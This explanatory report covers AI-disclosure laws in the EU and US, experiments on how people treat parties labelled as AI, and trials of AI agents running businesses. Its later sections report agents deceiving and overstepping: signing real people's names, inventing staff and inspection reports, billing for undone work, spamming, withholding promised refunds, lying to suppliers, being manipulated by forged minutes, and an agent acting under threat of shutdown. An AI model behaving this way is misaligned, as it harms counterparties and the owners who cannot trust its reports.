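A job applicant in Stockholm must be told that her interviewer is an AI if the interview takes place on or after 2 August 2026. On the European Commission's reading, Mona, the AI agent that hires the café's baristas, would have to state at the start of the call that it is an AI and that it is acting for Vectorview AB, the café's operating company. Mona hired its first baristas in the spring, before this duty applied.

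She would learn more under the EU's postponed rules. The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and Article 26(11) requires a business to inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty depends on how the business decides, so it would apply even if a human conducted the interview and an AI then ranked the candidates. None of the five laws comes closer to requiring a business to disclose that AI runs it, though this duty covers only one kind of decision. It was due to start in August 2026 but has been delayed until December 2027. Until then, an employer can avoid the AI Act's disclosure duties by having a person read out the agent's questions.

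### An AI writes to a licensing office

Article 50 did not yet apply when Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing office under two employees' names. On the Commission's reading, the same emails would probably breach it in two ways today, because they hid that a machine had written them and misrepresented who was behind them. It makes no difference that the reader was an official at work.

None of the four American laws would cover such an email, because a licence application is not a consumer transaction, a sale of merchandise or an attempt to win votes. An American official would have to rely on whatever law punishes false statements to a public authority. That may be the better remedy, because the harm in Stockholm came from signing with real people's names, and a bot disclosure law treats this the same as signing with an invented name.

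### An AI orders from a wholesaler

The wholesaler's rights depend on which state her company is in. In Pennsylvania, none of the four state laws protects her when the office-supplies shop's agent emails an order for $8,000 of paper and toner. If her company were in New Jersey, the shop would have to tell her in its first email that she was dealing with a bot, because that state's law covers communication with a "person in this State" in connection with a sale of merchandise, and it counts a company as a person.

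The shop might object that an email is not "online". New Jersey defines that word by reference to public-facing websites and to web, computer and mobile applications, and a court would have to decide whether an email program is one of these. California's definition is at least as hard to apply to email, and the state would also have to prove intent. If the shop wants the toner and means to pay for it, California's law probably does not help her.

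In the EU she should receive both an AI label and the buyer's name. If she has never dealt with the shop before, these are useful when combined with a search of the company register. Like Delaware's notice, they omit the agent's spending limit and whether anyone reviews its orders.

### A person sells at prices an AI set

None of the five laws applies when a human cashier rings up a mug whose price an AI chose, because the customer correctly believes she is dealing with a person. Utah's law requires an answer only if she asks whether she is interacting with a human or an AI, so the cashier need not tell her whether an AI set the price.

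Ordinary consumer law still applies. The European Commission notes that EU traders must describe the main characteristics of what they sell, and that these may include AI for a product such as a virtual coaching service. This duty is unlikely to help someone buying a mug, because the mug is the same whether a person or an AI priced it.

### Enforcement

Individuals cannot sue under California's bot law itself. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019). The original bill would also have helped the state find violations by requiring online platforms to take users' reports of undisclosed bots, respond quickly, and report regularly to the Attorney General (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1001*, 2018). The final law imposes no duty on platforms, so California gave up what would have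 been its best source of data on compliance.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill AB 410 almost six years after the existing law took effect, and its analysis cites no case brought under that law. This is only weak evidence that prosecutors have neglected the law, because the analysis is not a survey of enforcement. But the bill's author agreed to add an express enforcement clause, which would have let the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. The bill would also have dropped the intent test and required autonomous bots that could pass for human to identify themselves and answer truthfully. It stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

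The size of a penalty depends partly on how a court counts violations. Suppose forty customers ask an agent whether it is an AI, it hides that from all of them, and the court treats each case as a separate violation. Utah could impose fines of up to $100,000. In New Jersey, if the agent was selling merchandise, the total would be $2,500 for the first offence, $5,000 for the second and $10,000 for each of the other 38, or $387,500. A Utah court can also make the business give up money it received through the violation and pay it to the people it injured. The business cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI made the statement.

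In the EU, large providers face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized providers, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €200,000 that built its own agent would therefore risk a fine of at most €6,000, which could be less than the price of one large order.

Anyone in the EU, including a company, can complain to a national market surveillance authority. By December 2026, Article 50 had applied for only four months, which is too short to judge how seriously regulators will take such complaints. In Maine, the state can sue companies that fail to disclose their bots, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*. Enforcement that depends on complaints will tend to catch the least convincing bots, because customers who believe a bot is human have no reason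 to report it.

### Free speech

A disclosure law can raise a free-speech problem in the United States even if the disclosure is true. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 on this ground. It argued that a rule for all chatbots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. In its view, a rule about bots is a rule about human speech, because some chatbots only deliver answers that people wrote in advance and people code the more sophisticated ones.

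Another group, Oakland Privacy, worried about anonymity. People use aliases online to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, and the group expected whistleblowers to use bots for the same reason. One of its members had built a bot that posted a notice whenever a Bay Area council put surveillance technology on its agenda. That bot was openly a bot, but the group thought the 2018 law was right to focus on deception for money or votes.

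The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the First Amendment protects people, and protects a machine's output only so far as it expresses something a person chose to say. It drew on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that an AI's autonomy may weaken the link between its output and anyone's right to speak. The committee also pointed out that under the bill a bot could discuss anything once it had identified itself, and that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than restrictions on speech and routinely uphold them. It conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the rule would affect that person's rights. The bill's author agreed to exempt bots with human oversight, which removes many of these cases.

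This reply is strong when an agent runs a business, because the less the owner contributes to what his agent writes, the harder it is for him to claim that, for example, an order for flour is his own expression. Oakland Privacy's concern is also weaker here, because a company that wants thirty days' credit can hardly expect to stay anonymous.

The reply that only a machine is speaking would be weaker in defence of a law requiring companies to disclose that AI agents manage them. A line on an invoice saying so is the company's own statement about itself, and the law would require it even if a person wrote the invoice. A legislature would instead have to rely on the more lenient treatment of disclosure rules and on evidence that counterparties need the information.

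### Notices that people stop reading

The practical objection is that people ignore a notice they see everywhere. The European Commission calls this risk "banner blindness" and advises that one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. It recommends reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and complaints handling, and where people need to keep control of what an agent does.

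Article 50 also requires no notice where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average person must have almost no doubt, and a provider generally cannot rely on the exception if the public, including children and elderly people, can use the system. A visitor who picks up the café's wall telephone may well expect to reach Mona, but Mona should probably identify itself anyway. New Jersey's law has no exception for obvious bots, and Utah's safe harbour protects businesses that repeat the notice throughout a conversation.

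The extra notices are a small nuisance for a shopper who wants to know whether she is talking to a machine, but the miller has a more serious problem. If all twenty of the bakeries she supplies let agents handle their email, she will see the same label on every order, and she won't be able to tell from it whether the agent is passing on a manager's order or placing one that nobody has checked.

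## Whether people treat a party differently when told it is an AI

The machine penalty is the worse treatment a party gets just because people think it is an AI. Most studies that looked for one in sales calls, bargaining games and trust experiments found it, but its size varies a great deal, and under some conditions it disappears or reverses.

### Bargaining under an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States play an online game in groups of three. In each round, a group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the round by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds, and they could leave the third with nothing. A point was worth about 25p at the start and lost value steadily until it was worthless after two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player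 received a bonus based on one round picked at random.

The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every move. Players could not see their own label, so someone marked as an AI had no reason to start out bargaining differently from anyone else. In most comparisons of people and machines, the machine also behaves differently, which makes it hard to tell whether others are reacting to its behaviour or to what it is. This design avoids that problem by varying only the label.

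In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. The AI-labelled players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for the human-labelled players, but most of the gap came from worse terms. When they were in the deal, AI-labelled players got £0.873 on average, against £0.996 for human-labelled players. If they had joined deals as often as human-labelled players but still received £0.873 per deal, they would have earned about £0.77 a round, £0.11 less than human-labelled players.

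The difference appeared as early as the opening offers. Players marked as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players marked as AI, unaware of their own label, did much the same. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those marked as AI got less. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals. An AI-run bakery may instead find a mill willing to supply it but pay more for the flour. A regulator who checked only whether such businesses could find suppliers would miss most of the penalty.

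The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labeled human as when two were labeled AI. A town's only AI-run bakery might therefore fare worse than one of many, though a game among three strangers is weak evidence for that.

Some participants read that the AI players were acting independently, and others that they were acting for a person who had delegated the decisions. The gap was £0.160 under the first description and £0.148 under the second. This is little evidence that mentioning a person helps, although the data could not quite rule out a modest benefit. An agent may not get a better price by naming the bakery it is buying for.

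The experiment has some weaknesses. About a thousand of the 3,249 people who joined a group dropped out or failed a check, and the published counts do not show whether this happened more often under one label than the other. About 9% of the remaining players said they had doubted that the "AI" opponents were really AI, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

A bargaining game also differs from a flour order. A player gains every point she withholds from an opponent, whereas a miller who overcharges may lose the sale to another mill. The miller may also have a price list, a written contract and a court to go to, which the players lacked. Real agents also do not behave like people. A supplier who asked the Stockholm café for payment up front after Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails would be showing ordinary caution about Mona's conduct, not a machine penalty. So the 18% shows that a label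 alone can cost a party money, but it does not predict how much an AI-run business would lose.

### Sales calls and job offers by telephone

The best-known earlier result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not disclose they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

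Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was objectively competent.

RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans* describes a study that compared saying nothing with telling customers at the start, after the conversation, or after a purchase. Late disclosure reduced the damage to sales, as did customers' earlier experience with AI. But late disclosure protects sales partly because customers find out too late to act on it, and someone who would have refused to buy from a machine gains little from learning about it after paying. The EU's rule, which requires disclosure by the first interaction, is better for customers but worse for sellers.

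The lost sales did not necessarily hurt customers either. Some customers may have hung up before they could be talked into buying a product they didn't need.

A later field experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller effect. A voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers for YunYou Freight, a large Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. A more human-sounding voice, with interjections and filler words, increased response, call length and interest in accepting the order by 5.6% to 26.9%.

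The caller was offering these drivers work, so they are closer to a business's suppliers than to its customers. A driver who wants a load has a reason to stay on the line that someone receiving a sales call doesn't have. That may explain why disclosure had a much smaller effect here, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Either way, the 80% figure, which people often quote on its own, is not a general estimate of the effect of disclosure.

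### Fifty rounds with a disclosed bot

In a sales call the customer decides once. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) studied longer relationships in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

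Each of 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with the same partner, either a person or a learning program called S++. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. This separates the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what participants were told, because some people played a program they thought was human and others played a human they thought was a program.

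The program was better than people at keeping participants cooperating, as long as they believed it was human. Disclosure cut cooperation by about 10 percentage points and eliminated that advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the participant's partner had done so far. The effect never went away, even after dozens of rounds with a program that rewarded cooperation and forgave occasional lapses. The researchers also told 190 people beforehand that they would probably do better by treating the program as if it were human, but these people behaved just like those who had not heard the advice.

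The penalty may also have changed how the bot behaved. S++ lowers its expectations when a partner defects, and then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Bots that were disclosed as bots met more defection and ended with lower expectations. If a bakery's agent learned in a similar way, a mill that treated it with suspicion could turn it into the difficult customer the mill had feared. Suspicion may also lower the suspicious party's own earnings, since participants who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more, though this is only a correlation.

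### When an AI decides for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people treat an AI that decides on a principal's behalf. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five short games in pairs. In some cases ChatGPT made the decision for one of the two, and that person still received the winnings. People treated their partner worse in all five games when ChatGPT was deciding:

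| Game | What the figure measures | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Share who trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Share who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt (a joint project that pays best if both join) | Share who join | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game (both gain by making the same choice) | Share who make the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
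| Ultimatum game (one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything) | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The losses are modest but consistent. They were no smaller when people could adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences, or when the other player had experience with ChatGPT. The second result conflicts with the finding that experience with AI softened customers' reactions to a sales chatbot.

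Participants made two decisions in each game, one to apply if a person was deciding and one if ChatGPT was. Making both side by side may have encouraged them to decide differently and so exaggerated the effect. But this cannot explain the whole effect, because the penalty also appeared in the 50-round experiment, where each participant heard only one description of the partner.

When participants did not know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. So a vague notice such as "we may use AI to handle some orders" might not change how people treat a business, while a clear statement that an AI placed this order might lead them to treat it worse. Owners therefore have a reason to prefer the vague notice, though it is less useful to counterparties. Participants seem to have seen the advantage of hiding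 their use of ChatGPT, since they handed it 41% of their decisions when the other side would not find out and 38% when it would.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines whether people apply different standards to a machine acting for someone. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate it would be to split £10 in each of eleven ways with a recipient who has no say. About half read that the person dividing the money had handed the decision to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought others would find acceptable as well as their own opinions.

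People rated the machine's splits as less appropriate than a person's, although the most common response was the same. A second experiment, which brought the total to 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, found that people considered it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a person's, but no worse to have their own offer rejected by a machine than by a person. On this evidence, a bakery's agent could turn down a miller's quote without giving extra offence, but the miller might take a low opening bid from the agent worse than the same bid from a human buyer.

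### When the penalty shrinks or reverses

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, an October 2026 review, calls the machine penalty a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. The exceptions suggest what a business could do about the penalty.

How people treat an AI agent depends partly on how it behaves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, paired people with language-model agents in prisoner's dilemmas in which the players could first exchange messages. Agents instructed to care about fairness overcame the penalty, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. A bakery's agent that accepted every price a miller named would probably not be treated better for it.

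The power to respond to bad treatment also affects how people treat a supposed machine. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants. Players in such a game choose how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but it matched cooperation with supposed humans only when players could do both.

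Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no detectable penalty for the AI label in another public goods game. Three people played with a bot, which the screen described as either a human or an AI. Each player received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If all four put in everything, each got back 150. If one kept her 100 tokens while the others put in all of theirs, she ended up with 212.5 and the others each had 112.5.

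The 236 participants responded to how much the group had paid in, and their beliefs about what the fourth player was made little difference. Any effect of the label on their contributions was smaller than 5 tokens. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, and nearly a fifth of participants had doubts about who was in their group. The most likely reason for the result is that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed and had nothing in particular to hold against it. A shared fund in which many bakeries insure their suppliers might work like this, but a miller who sells to one bakery sees exactly what it orders and when it pays.

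The clearest reversal appears in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If the selector gave them away, the experimenters tripled them, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates a question. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

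The bots were the better choice. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while people in the same groups returned 11.4. But selectors who could not see which partners were bots chose bots and people about equally often. They misattributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's meanness to bots. They could have done much better by picking whoever wrote the longer message, since that was usually a bot.

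In a second experiment, some selectors could see who was a bot. In the first two rounds, these selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%. By the second half of the game, they were choosing bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The label hurt the bots at first but later helped them, because it let selectors track separately how bots and people behaved. A third experiment, with 18 rounds, confirmed the pattern. Selectors in that experiment who could not see the labels also came to prefer bots to people, but many of them stopped investing.

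These people may have learned when others did not because the bots in this experiment treated selectors far better than people did, and selectors could compare the two directly. After each round, they saw what both candidates had been willing to return. In the 50-round prisoner's dilemma, each participant had a single partner and could make no such comparison. In the bargaining game, the "AI" players were people, so the other players had no better conduct to discover. They could still have learned that the label meant nothing, but the gap hardly changed over ten rounds.

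A miller who supplies twenty bakeries is in a fairly good position to learn whether AI-run customers pay as reliably as the rest. She can only compare them if she knows which ones are AI-run, and well-run AI businesses might themselves accept this argument for disclosure. Her learning helps a new bakery less, because it needs thirty days' credit in its first month, when the bias is strongest. The result also depends on how the agents behave. GPT-4o was given hardly any instructions beyond the rules and was generous by default, whereas Luna was told to make a profit.

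Experience can also leave people too trusting. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that adults trusted an AI and a human equally at the start of a repeated investment game but invested more with the AI as the game went on. With the AI, they were more willing to continue after a loss and learned less from bad results. A supplier who reacted this way might keep giving credit to a failing business for longer if it was run by AI than if it was run by people.

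### Disclosing the agent's objective

A counterparty may care more about what the other party is trying to achieve than about whether it is an AI. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI's objective in a market for expert services, where customers cannot judge for themselves what they need. In car repair, for example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox rarely knows whether a cheaper part would have fixed the problem.

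In the experiment, a customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a cure is worth 10 to her. The expert can see which problem she has. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while a basic one costs 2 and cures only the small one. A customer who stays away gets 1.6.

Suppose the expert charges 5 and no rule requires him to cure the customer. If he cares only about profit, he gives everyone the basic treatment. It works half the time, so it is worth 5 to her on average. That leaves her with nothing after paying, so she does better to stay away. Now suppose an AI makes the expert's decisions, and she knows it aims to maximise what she and the expert earn together. For a big problem, the thorough treatment produces a joint gain of 4 (a cure worth 10, less the cost of 6), while the basic one produces a loss of 2. She can therefore expect a cure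 every time, which leaves her with 5 after paying the same price.

When human experts could delegate to an AI and choose its objective, most chose to maximise either the joint total for expert and customer or their own profit. Showing customers the objective made the market much more efficient, because they went to experts whose AI maximised the joint total. These markets also did better than markets with only human experts. The gains disappeared when customers could not see the objective.

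Telling customers only that the expert was an AI did much less good. Customers were less likely to approach an AI than a human when no rule obliged experts to cure them. They had some reason to be wary, because the AI experts, which ran on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, earned more than human experts at the customers' expense. Where an AI serves its customers worse, it is sensible for them to avoid it, and the label helps them do so.

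A business could apply the idea by disclosing, for instance, that its purchasing agent is instructed to find the lowest price or to keep suppliers for the long term. An owner cannot publish a human buyer's motives in this way. But the customers in the experiment saw the AI's real objective, while a miller would have to trust the bakery's description of it. Erlei accepts that some regulation may be needed to make such statements credible. Even a truthful statement would help only if the agent followed its instructions.

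### Expectations, guilt and exploitation

Researchers have several explanations for the penalty, and each suggests a different remedy.

People may expect a machine to be more rational than a person. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* reprints the abstract of a laboratory "beauty contest" experiment, in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone picks zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked zero. Someone who expects an AI to be purely rational might offer it less without meaning any harm, since a purely rational player should accept any offer above nothing. If this expectation is the main cause of the penalty, evidence of how the agent actually behaves should reduce it.

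But expectations do not fully explain why people avoid disclosed bots. In the first rounds of the selector experiment, people avoided them even though they did not expect the bots to return less.

People may also feel less guilty about treating a machine badly. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch titled *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment said they were less concerned about equality when the AI was deciding, even though a real person stood to lose. Reminding people of that person made no clear difference in the bargaining game, though it ought to restore some of the guilt. Other bargaining studies have found that people respond more favourably when they understand that a human benefits from the AI's earnings.

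A third possibility is that people expect an AI to be cooperative and take advantage of it. This differs from merely feeling no guilt, because people would seek out agreeable machines to profit from them. The bargaining game gives this only weak support. In two-player deals, people kept an average of 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "human" one, a difference that could be due to chance. If exploitation is the problem, a business needs an agent that can refuse a bad deal and charge for late delivery, and a friendlier notice will not help.

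These causes can operate together, and none of the experiments separates them cleanly. They may also differ from place to place, since earlier research found that people's cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries.

### Labels on a manager or a company

All of these experiments label a player, a caller or an expert. No published experiment appears to have told people that AI agents manage the company they are dealing with and then measured the terms they offered it. The closest work labels an individual manager.

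In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%. Workers were no less motivated and did not feel more unfairly treated, apparently because a poor rating from an AI upset them less than one from a person. Because the AI also rated and paid workers differently, the study does not isolate the effect of being told that a manager is an AI. But it suggests that staff could tolerate worse treatment from an AI manager, unlike customers, who treat an AI worse themselves. If so, the risk for someone who takes a job at an AI-run shop is that she might complain too little.

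In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), a human or AI manager decided who received an award. The manager was presented as male, female or neither. Winners thought better of male managers, whether human or AI. People who missed out were harsher on female managers, especially if they were AI. Luna, Mona and an agent that signs itself "Anna, Purchasing" all have women's names, so if people treat any of them worse, the name could be part of the reason.

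It is hard to guess how far any of this carries over to a company. A miller who reads that AI agents manage a bakery may still picture its owner and bakers and treat it much as before. Or she may mind more than she would about an AI-written email, because there may be nobody to overrule the agents. A researcher could test this by sending mills matched credit applications from similar bakeries. One version would say that an AI wrote the application, another would say that AI agents run the business, and a third would mention neither. The mills' replies would show whether either statement changed the price of the flour or the time allowed for payment.

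## Does being told lower the risk, and for whom

A mill that learns that an AI agent does a bakery's buying could insist on payment on delivery, so that it can't lose the price of the flour. It could instead charge the bakery 5% more, but it would be just as likely to go unpaid. In the bargaining experiments, people responded in the second way, giving worse terms to a party labelled as AI. Whether a warning also reduces losses depends on what goes wrong when agents run a business and whether the counterparty can do anything about it.

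Trials since 2025 give some idea of what goes wrong. In some, agents handled real money and dealt with real people. Others were simulations, so no actual customer or supplier could lose anything.

### Customers who talked a shop out of its stock

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic staff, who knew they were dealing with an AI and immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Most of the harm fell on the shop, and no outside supplier could lose money because Andon Labs was secretly acting as the wholesaler.

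The customers faced one real risk when Claudius, for a time, told them to send payments to an invented account on the payment app Venmo. Knowing that an AI had written the instructions gave them a reason to compare the account with the one on an earlier receipt. But new payment details are worth checking whoever sends them, because human fraudsters alter them too.

Claudius later got newer models, better records, a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, and payment links that let it charge customers before ordering their goods. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it became much better at dealing with well-meaning people but was still an easy target for anyone trying to exploit it. One employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.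 A counterparty who assumed that somebody at the business had checked the law would have been wrong, and a warning that AI agents ran it would at least have given her a reason to check for herself.

Andon Labs also had agents run vending machines at other companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes a customer, "Ben", who bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck in the same promotion, and the agent priced it at $1. The agent later cancelled orders from the promotion after someone asked whether the business could afford it. A customer who knew that an AI had set these prices could have guessed that a person reviewing them would reject them, and avoided making plans that relied on them.

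In November 2025 the machine went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could message it. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, described the result in an article carried by To Vima. One colleague took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and had soon lost more than $1,000.

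Anthropic then installed the newer version, with another agent, Seymour Cash, supervising it. It held out until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again. The model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic sells, and newer models may well be harder to fool. But Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna, the agent at Andon Market, let its first customer take a sweatshirt worth about $70 after he mentioned that he might make a video about the shop.

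The journalists did not need to be warned that an AI ran the business, because they were the ones doing the damage. A warning would have helped a wholesaler who supplied the snacks on thirty days' credit, though these trials did not include one. She could have asked for payment up front instead, and would then have been paid however cheaply the machine sold them.

### Made-up staff and unordered work

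Some of the vending agents also gave customers false information. When a member of Andon Labs asked who made sure that prices were fair, one agent described a pricing team that did not exist. When asked for names, it gave four and said that at least two of these people reviewed every price change. When asked for the latest safety inspection report, the same model, a small one from OpenAI, made up an inspection with a date and findings.

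This is a serious problem for a miller who asks a bakery in writing whether a person approves its orders, because "the pricing team" is the kind of answer she hopes for. If she knows that an agent may have written it, she can ask to speak to one of the four by telephone, or get the inspection report from the inspector. The warning helps her know which evidence to distrust. A false answer might also let her out of the contract, but only once she discovers it was false.

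AI agents targeted strangers in a 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the lab gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The lab voided the invoices immediately. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. The lab's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent spent 24 hours trying to promote a phone app and also lied and sent spam.

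An AI label on Qwen's invoices would have helped little. Firms that match each invoice to an order would have rejected them anyway, and those that pay small bills without checking them might not have read the label. With a label on the messages, the job seekers could have deleted them sooner.

More recent models generally behave better, but not uniformly. Starting on 30 November 2026, three of them ran fifteen small online businesses for 77 hours on Pion, Andon Labs' platform. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. Google's Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not have and twice entered invented birth dates on forms, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was so cautious about delivery times that it turned away paying customers.

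The rules of this trial protected customers whether or not they knew about the AI. The businesses had to give refunds easily and deliver within 24 hours, and they could not send unsolicited messages. For most purchases a refund is better than a warning, because the customer does not have to foresee the problem. But Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business called Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales. A refund would not help a family much if the programmes did not arrive before the service. A family that knew nobody was watching the order could have asked a local printer instead.

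### Unpaid refunds and invented quotes

The best-known reports of agents cheating their counterparties come from simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a related version, the Arena, several models compete. According to Daily Sabah, the agent in a vending simulation promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

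Much of this concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in early 2026. In one case the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, according to the business magazine Inc. The model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year. Claude World, a website that summarised the findings, reports that the model also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it had bought from competitors. It also cited quotes from rival suppliers that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

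A real supplier could have protected herself against the lie about loyalty by paying the discount as a rebate once the buyer had ordered 500 units a month. She could also have asked to see the rival quote. A customer owed $3.50 could have disputed the charge with her card company. These defenses also work against human buyers and sellers, so a careful counterparty would not need the warning that AI agents run the business.

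The risk also varies a lot between models. Across six runs of the Arena, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. It had some grounds for this, because every report to management in the simulation got the same automatic reply and nobody ever intervened. Ignoring those emails would carry a penalty if the owner read complaints.

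Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that several earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds and that Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, did not. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a newer model that falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. A label that says only "AI" would not distinguish between these two models. Naming the model would be more informative, but the information would soon be out of date. A business could switch from one model to the other overnight, and its suppliers would need to be told about the switch.

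### Cass and the begging agents

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes how the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media and a payment card for about two weeks. When told to report a pothole in London, Cass filed the complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with her real name. Without a warning, the member's staff had little reason to doubt a letter signed by an actual constituent. If they had been warned, they could have asked Fry to confirm that she had written it, which would have caused a short delay.

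Cass also opened an online shop selling mugs. Fry's team told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, disclosed that it was an AI and explained the deadline, but it sold nothing.

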